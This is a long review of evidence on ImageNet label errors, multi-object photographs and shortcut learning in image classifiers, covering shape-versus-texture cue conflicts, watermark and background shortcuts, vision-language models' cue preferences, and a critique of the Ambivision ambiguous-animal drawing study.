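Tsipras and colleagues measured how much ImageNet's labeling problems came from asking workers a yes-or-no question. They took 10,000 validation photographs and gathered about 14 candidate labels for each, using the original label and the top five answers from ten classifiers. The first task, CONTAINS, repeated ImageNet's procedure. Nine workers looked at a grid of 48 photographs and marked the ones containing a given class. The labels that workers accepted most often for each photograph formed its shortlist for the second task, CLASSIFY. Nine workers saw one photograph with its shortlist, chose one label for each distinct object, and identified the main object.

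In the CONTAINS task, workers accepted another label at least as often as the original for nearly 40% of photographs. They often accepted as many as ten labels for a photograph in which they saw only one object, but chose far fewer when given a shortlist of labels. ImageNet's majority vote was therefore a weak filter, and the search engine's errors were likely to remain in the dataset.

Workers also could not separate some pairs of classes, and accepted both labels for photographs of either class. Classifiers tell some of these pairs apart well, so those photographs must differ in ways that untrained workers miss. For other pairs, even the best classifiers were less than 40% accurate and chose between the two classes little better than chance. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the searches had mixed up the photographs for such pairs, and mention "rifle" and "assault rifle" as classes with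 very similar meanings.

Annotators in the CLASSIFY task identified at least two objects in 2,156 of the 10,000 photographs. When only the original label counted as correct, classifiers were more than ten percentage points less accurate on these photographs than on the whole set. The gap almost disappeared when the label of any object in the photograph counted. The classifiers had been recognising objects in these photographs about as well as in the others, but the original scoring had marked many of their correct answers wrong.

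People can also disagree about a single object. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) studied 10,668 photograph-label pairs. The pairs came from a contest to find mistakes in machine-made labels, so they are harder than average. Nineteen raters from the United States, India and Canada said whether each label applied. For 8,326 of the pairs, 14 new raters then judged whether a machine's answer about the label was correct, which is logically the same question. Across both tasks, 38.5% of pairs had no two-thirds majority for yes or no. Raters were often split or unsure about the label "bird", including for paintings of birds, a team mascot and a whole roast chicken. For one drawing, 92% of the American raters accepted "bird", while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure.

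The verdict changed between the two wordings for 35.8% of the pairs. Nearly all of these moved into or out of the ambiguous group, and only 15 switched between a clear yes and a clear no. Some changes were inevitable, because the raters were different for each wording and the researchers had picked many of the pairs for their disagreement. Still, in a statistical model of the answers, the wording accounted for 7.9% of the variation, the label for 5.7%, and the rater's country for 1.0%.

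### Current counts and scores

Estimates of how many ImageNet photographs have several correct labels have risen as researchers have looked more closely. Volkov and colleagues report 14.9% for ReaL, 21.6% for Tsipras and colleagues, and 33.3% for their own 2026 labels. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but annotators began finding things a few dozen pixels across that were recognisable only from context, so the team now asks for whatever stands out on first viewing. The rate depends on how hard people look, so there is no single true figure, but by any of these counts it is at least one photograph in seven. Another 3.8% contain nothing from the 1,000 classes.

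The new labels have changed scores very unevenly. These are Volkov and colleagues' figures for the photographs that contain at least one ImageNet class:

| Model | Original label | Any correct label |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| SigLIP2-g (matches images to text) | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (writes text) | 72.5% | 77.6% |
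| Qwen3-VL (writes text) | 71.0% | 77.0% |

The models that write text gave free-form answers, and the researchers matched each answer to the nearest class name, so some of these models' remaining shortfall may come from the matching.

Accepting any correct label also hides which object a model tends to name. On photographs with several labels, GPT-5.4's answer matched the largest object 51% of the time. Accepting the second-largest as well raised this to 72%, and accepting all of them raised it to 77%. The corresponding figures for SigLIP, an earlier image-text model, were 57%, 81% and 87%. Both models evidently favour large objects, as expected of models that average over the picture, but they often name a smaller one. When the researchers cut out the objects and tested them separately, in roughly 10% of photographs models failed on the largest object but recognised another, which could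 be enough for a correct answer on the full photograph.

Label errors matter most to anyone who collects the pictures that classifiers get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) took 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels and found 1,892 validation photographs that all of them missed. Among those with a settled new annotation, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were the kind a tester would hope for, with a correct label, one object, and no classifier naming anything actually in the picture. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives typical examples of wrong labels, such as a digital watch labelled "stopwatch" and a warplane labelled "projectile", and also lists labels that are too broad or too narrow.

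In an earlier study, *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 11 very different models and found that all of them, or all but one, misclassified 11.5% of the validation photographs. They concluded that label errors had only a minor influence, but they had relied on software to find those errors. Guo used a filter that was about as strict, selecting the 10.8% of photographs that four models all misclassified, and human relabellers found that 41% of those had wrong labels. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but the software evidently missed many label errors.

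Adding correct labels without removing wrong ones can also inflate a model's score. Guo rescored half of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that the CLIP model failed to classify under 324 crops. In 32% of the pictures checked, none of the accepted labels was correct. When Guo added annotators' labels but kept the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. On pictures that contained an ImageNet class, counting only the annotators' labels raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%. Most of the eight-point gain disappeared because the model also lost credit for naming things that were not in the picture.

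### Labelling habits or visual cues

Beyer and colleagues examined 253 ImageNet classes whose objects often appear together or whose names mean the same thing. In these classes, the best classifiers match the original label more often than an unbiased oracle does by guessing among the correct labels. The researchers concluded that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in the labelling.

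Alternatively, the label may follow something visible. A search for "desktop computer" may return pictures of a whole desk, while a search for "monitor" may return pictures in which the screen fills the frame. A classifier that learned this pattern would be naming the subject of the photograph, as a person might. Tsipras and colleagues have evidence against the simplest version of this idea. In 650 of their 2,156 multi-object photographs, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the original label. Classifiers still gave those photographs their original label much more often than a random choice among the objects would.

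Their best example is the pickelhaube, the spiked German helmet. Workers tend to call the military uniform the main object, and classifiers answer "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the classifiers have learned that uniforms are common in pickelhaube photographs but not the other way round. A classifier could exploit that without any suspicious cue, however. Suppose both classes have equally many photographs. If a photograph shows both objects, the chance that its label is "pickelhaube" is

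$$P(\text{pickelhaube} \mid \text{both}) = \frac{a}{a + b}$$

where $a$ is the share of pickelhaube photographs that show a uniform and $b$ is the share of uniform photographs that show a pickelhaube. If $a$ were 60% and $b$ were 2%, the chance would be 97%. A classifier that recognised both objects perfectly and always named the rarer one would then far exceed the oracle's 50%, and its answer would be true of the picture every time. It would have learned a habit of the labelling, but "shortcut" seems the wrong word unless it also answers "pickelhaube" for a uniform with no helmet.

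Wrongly labeled photographs make a cleaner test, because the habit and the picture lead to different answers. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* covers 2,972 photographs where annotators found at least one ImageNet class but rejected the original label. The paper's reported accuracies let readers calculate how often each model gave the rejected label.

| Model | Gave the rejected original label | Gave a label the annotators accepted |
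|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 58% | 29% |
| SigLIP2-g | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30% | 39% |

EVA-02 had not trained on these photographs, yet it gave the rejected label twice as often as an accepted one. The most likely reason is that its training photographs came from the same kind of searches and contain the same mistakes. But the annotators were not always right. In a second round, they rechecked photographs where GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, and in about half the cases they adopted its answer or added it to their own. Some of the rejected labels are probably correct, which would also help explain why models without EVA-02's training on ImageNet labels give them so often.

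When Beyer and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 for 900 passes through the data instead of 90, its accuracy on the original labels barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.9%, but its ReaL accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.6%. They then removed the roughly 10% of training photographs whose labels did not match a stronger classifier's predictions. After 900 passes through the rest, the network reached 77.4% on the original labels and 83.3% on ReaL. So classifiers do learn patterns specific to the labelling, at least where the labels are wrong. It remains unclear how much of their success on photographs with several correct labels comes from learning such patterns.

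Relabelling shows how many photographs have several correct labels and how many correct answers the old scoring rejected, but not which cue led to an answer, because the photographs stay the same. To find out whether a classifier needs the helmet to answer "pickelhaube", someone would have to paint it out. Cropping comes closer to such a test. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole photographs to 77.8% on crops made by Volkov and colleagues, each as large as possible while containing only one labelled object. But a crop removes the surroundings, changes the object's apparent size and takes away the choice of an easier object, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these changes alone.

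Even knowing which cue a classifier used might not settle whether that cue was a shortcut. Two of the photographs that Volkov and colleagues discuss show white cream on someone's skin. The annotators labeled one as body paint because the background looked like a festival and the other as sunscreen because the background was a beach, though they could not rule out either label for either picture. A classifier that relied on the background would be using the same cue as the annotators.

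## Images that set two cues against each other

In an ordinary photograph, the cues to an object usually agree. A cat has a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a classifier that answers "cat" could be using either one. A cue-conflict image separates them, for example by giving a cat's outline the surface of another animal. The classifier's answer then shows which cue influenced it more. Such an image is deliberately ambiguous, and it tests for shortcuts only if there is a reason to call one of the two answers wrong.

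### A cat in elephant skin

The best-known test of this kind comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They asked whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the time, recognise objects by shape or by texture. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories. The categories were five animals, such as cats and elephants, five vehicles, and six household objects, such as bottles and clocks. They also collected three texture pictures per category, such as patches of skin for elephants. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so their textures were pictures of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

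The researchers merged the pictures by style transfer, a technique better known for repainting photographs in the style of Van Gogh. An algorithm adjusts an image step by step, guided by a reference network's responses to it. It makes the responses at each position resemble those for the cat photograph, which preserves the outline. It also makes the statistics of which responses occur together, regardless of position, resemble those for the elephant skin, which supplies the texture. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture category, 1,280 in all, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

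Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories. They then computed shape bias, which is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers.

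| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Shown a cat in elephant skin, people mostly answered "cat" and the networks mostly answered "elephant".

Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues show the number of these answers only in small bar charts, and remark that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that 67.3% of ResNet-50's answers matched one of the two cues. Over all the images, the model named the shape on about 15%, the texture on 52% and something else on 33%. It still clearly favoured texture, but reading its 22% shape bias as the share of all images on which it named the shape correctly would overestimate how often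 it did so.

Changing the training images can reverse a network's preference for texture without changing its design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Another ResNet-50, trained on these images, had a shape bias of 81%.

### An easy cue and a hard one

In the elephant-skin test, nobody knows exactly how well shape and texture each predicted the labels during training. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, controlled this by building the training images themselves. Each one was a handwritten digit stacked on a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other always paired a 1 with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to determine the label.

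Four kinds of network trained on these images all reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks used, the researchers replaced one half at a time with the same half of another, randomly chosen image. Swapping the photographs left the networks' scores essentially unchanged, while swapping the digits scrambled them, as expected if the networks used only the digits. The photographs also contained enough information to classify most of the images, since a GoogLeNet trained to tell the cars from the trucks without any digits reached 95.4%.

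The digit was the more accurate cue, at 100% against 95.4%, but the networks may have relied on it because it was easier to learn. Shah and colleagues found that ease mattered more than accuracy in experiments on artificial numerical data. They gave small networks one simple cue that was right 95% of the time and many complicated cues that were always right. The networks used only the simple cue and reached about 95% accuracy on new data, although the same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed that cue.

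*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeats the stacked-digit test with all ten digits and ten classes of photograph, and again finds that the network relies mainly on the digits. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the leading components of trained networks, which it calls "top ranks", and finds that networks generally do respond to the photographs. These findings are compatible, because a network may respond to the photograph and still classify every image by its digit.

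A 0 stacked on a truck brings two rules into conflict, "0 or 1" and "car or truck", which fitted the training labels equally well. The labels don't determine which rule is correct, so the digit is a shortcut only if the tester decides that the task was to classify vehicles. By that standard, a network that relies on the digit will fail badly on trucks with no digit above them.

### Several shortcuts at once

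Watermarks are a cleaner case, because "watermark" is not the correct label for any image in ImageNet. Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters naming a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton photographs in the validation set have one, and ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of those photographs correctly, compared with 76% over all classes.

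Li and colleagues made a test set, ImageNet-W, by laying a transparent watermark that repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" over every validation photograph. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. One watermarked pencil sharpener was classified as a carton. Across the models tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Three versions of CLIP, none of them trained on ImageNet's labels, lost only 4 to 5 points but still gained 12 to 16 on cartons. The researchers also found watermarked cartons in the web collections used to train some of these models.

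UrbanCars is a set of composite images with two cues that can mislead a classifier. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks and vans. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country background, with a second object to its right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the second object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both cues therefore match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set contains all combinations equally often. Accuracy on city cars with a country background and a fire hydrant, for example, shows the effect of a misleading background alone.

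Many existing methods for removing shortcuts reduced a model's reliance on one cue but increased its reliance on the other, hence the title. This makes sense because a method that makes the background useless still leaves the cow, a cue that is right 95% of the time in these pictures and probably easier to learn than the shape of a van.

The same thing may happen with texture and watermarks, but the evidence is mixed. Training ResNet-50 on the repainted photographs, which is meant to stop it relying on texture, increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 40 points to 52. With 50 validation photographs per class, that difference is six photographs. Over all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by 17.3 points for the network trained on repainted photographs and by 26.7 points for the ordinary one.

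### From a choice to a shortcut

The argument from a cue-conflict image to a shortcut goes like this:

1. The model chose cue A over cue B.
2. A and B were equally visible.
3. A is not what the task asks for.
4. Therefore the model relies on a shortcut.

Only part of this argument is needed to show that the watermark caused an error. Adding the watermark changed the classifier's answer to "carton", which is wrong for a pencil sharpener regardless of the other cues. The elephant-skin case is harder to judge because every step of the argument can be disputed.

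Even the claim that the networks chose texture is uncertain. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the transferred textures also contain colour and pieces of outline. The bottle texture, for example, consists of small bottles, so a network that answers "bottle" may be recognising their shape. Kim and colleagues found, across many networks, that the classes a network recognised well from the transferred texture tended to be ones it also recognised from silhouettes or edges. This is weaker evidence, because some classes may be easy to recognise in any form.

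### Equal visibility

Geirhos and colleagues checked that the networks could classify each object and each texture before merging them, but merging can hide either one. Kim and colleagues mention a keyboard that disappears under elephant skin. In their study, 88 people classified images from the original test and from a new one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's agreement on the original images was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People's shape bias of 96% may therefore be partly due to textures they could not identify. This would also help explain a control experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore shape and report texture, yet their answers still had a shape bias of about 70%.

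Burgert and colleagues add that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have biased them towards shape. The images probably biased the networks towards texture. Style transfer covers both the cat and the background with elephant skin, so a network that averages evidence over the whole picture has far more places with texture than with informative pieces of outline. The images therefore favoured shape for people and texture for networks, which is the same difference the experiment found.

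Geirhos and colleagues had tried another kind of image, in which the texture fills the object's silhouette and the background stays white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images, as expected from the argument about the background. People still preferred shape, so the difference between people and networks did not come from style transfer alone.

Changing the visibility of the cues also changes the score, even when the model stays the same. In a 2024 study, Gavrikov and colleagues tested LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a vision-language model whose shape bias was 59%. Adding noise to the images, which hides fine texture, raised the shape bias to as much as 89.5%. Cutting the images into small patches and shuffling them, which breaks up shapes, lowered it to 8.4%.

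Kim and colleagues instead measure how well a model recognises each cue on its own. Their test has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. A model scores 1 on an image if it ranks the correct class first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth, and they average these scores separately for shape and texture. By this measure, the texture share of a standard ResNet-50 is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images. The 0.49 depends on which classes they picked, so it does not prove that the network is neutral. It also measures how well the network recognises each cue more than which cue it relies on when the two conflict, since a model could recognise both perfectly and still always classify by the same one.

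Scoring shape and texture separately reveals a serious fault in the shape-bias ratio, which can rise even as a network gets worse at recognizing shape. Kim and colleagues gradually reduced the precision of the weights in several ResNets, down to two bits per weight, which makes the networks worse at everything. Shape bias on the original images went up, but the scores for shape and texture on the pure cues both went down.

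### Whether texture is the wrong cue

Participants in the original experiment were told that no answer was wrong, and the picture does contain elephant skin, so it would be odd to mark a network wrong for answering "elephant". In the 2024 study, Gavrikov and colleagues say that, from an information perspective alone, either label or both would be correct.

A network can often label an ImageNet photograph correctly without using shape, because the texture in small patches is enough to predict the label. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network called BagNet that can only combine evidence from separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the outline of a cat. Its top five answers included the correct label for 70% of ImageNet photographs, but this fell to 10% when they trained and tested it on the repainted photographs.

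In some domains, texture nearly defines the class, so relying on it is not a shortcut. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended on texture more than networks trained on everyday photographs or medical images, presumably because a field or a residential area is a pattern with no outline of its own.

The best argument for calling texture a shortcut is that it fails when conditions change, because noise and bad weather destroy fine patterns before they destroy outlines. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on both ordinary and repainted photographs reduced a standard measure of error under 15 kinds of image corruption from 76.7 to 69.3. But the network with a shape bias of 81%, trained only on repainted photographs, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network. A high shape bias was evidently not enough to make a network robust,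 and the joint training may have helped because its images were more varied.

Whether texture is a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. Texture is the wrong cue to depend on if the classifier has to recognise cats in fog or in line drawings. But if its job is to label more photographs like those it was trained on, answering "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin shows that it gives more weight to one of two cues that both worked in training.

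### Preferring a cue and needing it

A classifier that prefers texture when texture and shape disagree might still perform well without texture. Burgert and colleagues tested this by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, without adding a conflicting one. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while preserving edges, and removed colour. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table shows how much accuracy some of them retained, as a percentage of their accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

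| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shape of an object's parts, such as an ear or a wheel, and are not inherently biased towards texture. But comparing the columns is risky because the treatments differed in strength. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while 6 by 6 shuffling left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet.

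Comparing the rows is safer because the people and the networks saw the same pictures. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's by a fiftieth. The network relied on texture much more than people did, though it relied even more on local shape. Modern training narrowed the gap without changing the architecture, and CLIP came close to people on every test. An old ResNet-50's score on the elephant-skin test is therefore a poor guide to later classifiers.

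### Vision-language models

A tester can ask a model that takes instructions to use the other cue. In 2024, Gavrikov and colleagues gave the elephant-skin images to vision-language models, with the 16 categories as options. Shape bias ranged from 48% for OpenAI's GPT-4V to 74%, and between 9% and 40% of answers matched neither cue, depending on the model. The shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, varied between 49% and 72% with different prompts. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

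In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested recent open-weight models on seven other cue conflicts. They used photographs from 16 classes and put every class in every role equally often, so that a model's preference for one class could not be mistaken for a preference for a cue. Some images show two objects side by side, one above the other, or one partly in front of the other. Others show a word across a picture of something else, or combine three pictures, one in each of the red, green and blue channels.

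Of the last two kinds, one blends the coarse, blurry structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. The other relies on any image being a sum of waves, and takes the strength of each wave (its amplitude) from one photograph and its position (its phase) from another. Ten people also answered for each image. For nearly all the models, well over 90% of answers named one of the objects present, so the score excluded far fewer answers than in the original test. The table gives preference shares for the cue named in each row.

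| Cue | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, over right | 51% | 72% | 47% | 53% |
| Top, over bottom | 51% | 69% | 35% | 62% |
| Foreground, over background | 60% | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Coarse structure, over fine detail | 80% | 44% | 60% | 56% |
| Phase, over amplitude | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictured object, over written word | 68% | 93% | 57% | 88% |
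| Green, over red and blue | 71% | 58% | 55% | 47% |

The models share no common profile, and they do not differ from people in any one general way. Results vary even within a model family. The smallest Qwen3.5 model mostly followed the written word and named the pictured object in only 29% of its matching answers, while the largest named the object in 97%.

A preference for the left-hand object is not a shortcut, since both objects are there and the models were asked only which option best describes the image. The preference is also easy to change. When asked about the left or the right half, all three models in the table named the requested object at least 99.9% of the time. Prompts directing Qwen3.5-9B to the written word raised that word's share of its answers from 12% to 98.5%, and prompts directing it to the object raised the object's share to 96.5%. The model could use either cue,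 and its original answers showed only its default when the prompt specified neither. Examples worked much less well than instructions. After five examples in which the written word was the answer, models could often state the rule but seldom followed it.

Instructions had much less effect for coarse structure and fine detail. With the best prompts, Qwen3.5-9B reached 63% for the coarse object and 58% for the fine one. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal signals to identify both objects. These classifiers reached 96 to 99% for objects in different positions but at most 72% for coarse and fine objects, which suggests that the two cues were not equally available to the models.

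They then added a few learned inputs to the part of the model that processes the image, without changing the model's weights. With these, Qwen3.5-9B named the coarse object in 99% of its matching answers and the fine one in 87%. The picture therefore contained the information and the model could use it, even though it had failed to follow the prompt. The same method failed for amplitude and phase. Qwen3.5-9B still named the amplitude object in only 0.1% of its matching answers, and people, with no special instructions, had named it in under 3%. The phase answers don't show a preference between two visible objects, because the amplitude object is barely visible to anyone.

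## Training classifiers on drawings of one animal inside another

Newen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to draw one animal inside the body of another and kept the drawings in which both were visible. They did this instead of using style transfer, which merges two pictures by a fixed procedure and often leaves one of them hard to see. They trained classifiers on the drawings, which they call Ambivision, to find out what helps a network recognise an animal that shares its outlines with another.

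### Making Ambivision

Ambivision has over 200 drawings, 41 of them in colour. Each drawing took about 150 prompts, roughly 30,000 in all, and convincing colour illusions were the hardest to get. *Uncertainty Quantification for Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning* (Newen, 2025), a doctoral thesis that also describes the study, gives an example. ChatGPT expanded a typed request for a black-and-white "fusion of a tiger and a falcon" into a longer prompt for a picture that looks like a tiger about to pounce from one angle and a falcon diving at its prey from another.

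The researchers asked ChatGPT for different styles and poses so that no class would always look the same. It kept drawing owls face-on, but asking for flying owls helped. The team also left out drawings in which the two animals had the same eye position and gaze, so any finding that these features help comes from pictures chosen so that eyes and gaze distinguish the animals.

Each drawing comes with both animals' labels, a box around each animal, and each animal's eye position and gaze direction. The eye position is a point $e = (e_x, e_y)$, for the right eye if both are visible. The direction the head faces is an arrow $d = (d_x, d_y)$ of length one. The researchers define gaze as

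$$g = e + \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ is a length that depends on the size of the image. If a horse's eye is at (100, 80), the horse looks along the positive x-axis and $\alpha$ is 40, then $g$ is (140, 80). So $g$ is really a point, the tip of an arrow that starts at the eye. An animal that looks straight at the viewer has $d = (0, 0)$, and the formula then gives an arrow with no length.

### Marking the eye and the gaze

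Newen and colleagues took five networks already trained on ImageNet (three ResNets and two VGGs, an older design) and trained them further on four versions of the drawings. One version had no marks, and the others had arrows showing gaze, a circle around the eye, or marks in random places. They tried three learning rates and up to 1,000 passes through the data, and counted an answer as correct if it named either animal.

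Arrows and eye circles each raised accuracy by "over 20%", apparently percentage points, and both did better than random marks. Circling the eye worked best, and the circle only had to be near the eye. Even the best networks evidently still got many drawings wrong under this lenient rule, since the accuracy scales on Newen's plots are marked only up to 60%.

The researchers also supplied the eye position and gaze direction as numbers. They joined these to the network's features just before the final layer and trained a small extra network on the combination. Accuracy did not detectably increase.

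They conclude that the eye and the direction of gaze are general concepts that help a classifier with ambiguous animals, but the experiment better supports a simpler explanation, that the marks showed the networks where to find a head. The direction of gaze could plausibly help with a picture like the duck-rabbit, where a viewer who knows that the animal is looking left will see a duck.

The arrows did worse than the circles, even though an arrow starts at the eye and so marks the same location while adding a direction. This suggests that direction wasn't the useful part, but it isn't conclusive, because an arrow covers more of the drawing and animals facing the viewer may have had no visible arrow. The success of roughly placed circles also suggests that location was what mattered. A head usually identifies the species better than a patch of fur does, and in these drawings the fur may belong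 to either animal.

The failure of the numerical eye coordinates fits this explanation. A convolutional network can combine a drawn circle with the beak beside it because both are in the same part of the image. The coordinates are added only after a ResNet has averaged its features over the whole picture, when it can no longer use (100, 80) to pick out the features at that position. Adding gaze direction late should matter less, because a network that had narrowed the answer to "duck or rabbit" could still use "looking left" at the last step. The coordinates' failure therefore counts somewhat against the gaze explanation, though a network with hundreds of features and so few training pictures may simply not have used a few extra numbers.

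Newen and colleagues varied both eye position and gaze within each class. If either had still predicted the label, the numbers should have helped as much as the arrows, since they contain the same information. The arrows could still have been a shortcut if they indicated which of the two animals to name. The researchers recorded the gaze of both animals but do not say whether they drew one arrow per picture or two. If they drew only one, for the animal whose label they used in training, a network that already recognised both animals could learn to name the marked one.

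### Missing details

The effect of such a pointer depends on the scoring. When only one label counts, the pointer could raise the score of a network that recognises both animals from 50% to 100% without improving its recognition. When either label is accepted, the same network already scores 100% without the pointer. The pointer might still help a weaker network by making the training labels less contradictory.

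A pointer could also help explain Newen and colleagues' remark that they got "the same results" when only one animal counted as correct. If they mean that the networks almost never named the other animal, this could be because the networks trained on only one of each picture's labels, or because a mark showed which animal was the designated one. If they mean only that marks helped under both rules, a pointer could account for part of the gain under the strict rule. They do not say which label or labels the networks learned from.

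The paper describes arrows on the training drawings but does not say whether the test drawings had them too. If they did, the networks received a hint that ordinary pictures don't contain. That could be useful where a person or an eye detector can supply the hint, but it would not show that the networks had become better at recognising animals without help. A gain on test drawings without arrows would be much more impressive, because it would mean that the networks had learned something from the arrows that they could still use without them.

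The size of the test set is also missing. If the researchers held back 40 of about 200 drawings, a gain of 20 points would mean eight more drawings classified correctly, and an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 8 points. All five networks showed the gain, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain it. But if they were all tested on the same drawings, their agreement is only weak evidence that the gain would extend to other drawings.

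Newen and colleagues do not report how many drawings each class has, so readers cannot work out the score a network would get by always giving the most common label. That score would be the same for all four versions of the drawings, so it can't explain the gain, but readers could use it to judge whether the networks trained without marks had learned much. The setting "allowing up to 1000 classes" makes the task sound harder than it was, because a network trained on animal drawings soon stops giving non-animal labels. The labels may also overlap. Newen and colleagues mention bird, eagle and owl classes but do not say whether "bird" counts as correct for an eagle.

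### Runs that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would train networks with and without marks and test each of them on both marked and unmarked drawings. With so few drawings, the researchers should repeat it on many different splits, so that every drawing serves as a test picture at some point. A few further runs would help to show why the marks work:

| Run | If gaze direction helps | If the mark shows where the head is | If the mark alone predicts the label |
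|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the arrows in the test drawings, keeping their starting points | Accuracy falls | Little change | Accuracy falls if direction is the cue |
| Train and test with a circle around the beak or muzzle | Smaller gain than with arrows | About the same gain as with eye circles | Gain remains if position is the cue |
| Show the marks on a blank page | No better than the best constant answer | No better than the best constant answer | Better than the best constant answer |

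Another useful test would be to move the circle in a single drawing from the horse's eye to the penguin's. If the answer changes from "horse" to "penguin", the mark determines which of the two correct labels the network gives. The preference for one animal would then come from the marked picture rather than from the network itself.

### Four ways to show what a network used

Newen and colleagues also use the drawings to criticise heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's answer. They argue that when two animals share the same pixels, the maps for both labels can look identical and so cannot explain why the classifier chose one label over the other.

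One of the methods they tried, Grad-CAM, works on the coarse grid of features inside a convolutional network. Let $A_n^k$ be the strength of feature $k$ in cell $n$ and $o_c$ the score for class $c$. Grad-CAM measures how much the score would change if each feature became slightly stronger, averages that over all $N$ cells to get a weight for the feature, and adds up the weighted features in each cell:

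$$M_n^c = \max\left(0, \sum_k w_k^c A_n^k\right), \qquad w_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\partial o_c}{\partial A_n^k}$$

For a ResNet, whose last step is linear, Grad-CAM gives nearly the same map as scoring every cell separately, as Karjauv did, and then dropping the negative scores. The map is coarse because each cell of the usual seven-by-seven grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide, and a penguin's eye may take up only part of one cell. In Newen and colleagues' example, Grad-CAM failed to separate the animals where their bodies merge.

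Integrated gradients assigns a number to every pixel instead. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, and fades in the real image $x$ by degrees. At each stage it measures how much a small change in pixel $i$ would affect the class score $F$, and then averages over the stages:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The numbers for all pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. For a drawing of a rabbit and a bear, the map for "bear" clearly marked the rabbit's head, and the maps for both labels marked part of the bear's face.

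Most of Newen and colleagues' drawings are black and white, so the baseline could matter a great deal, but they do not say which one they used. If the baseline is black, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so black lines get no credit however much the network depends on them. *XRAI* (2019) deals with this by combining black and white baselines.

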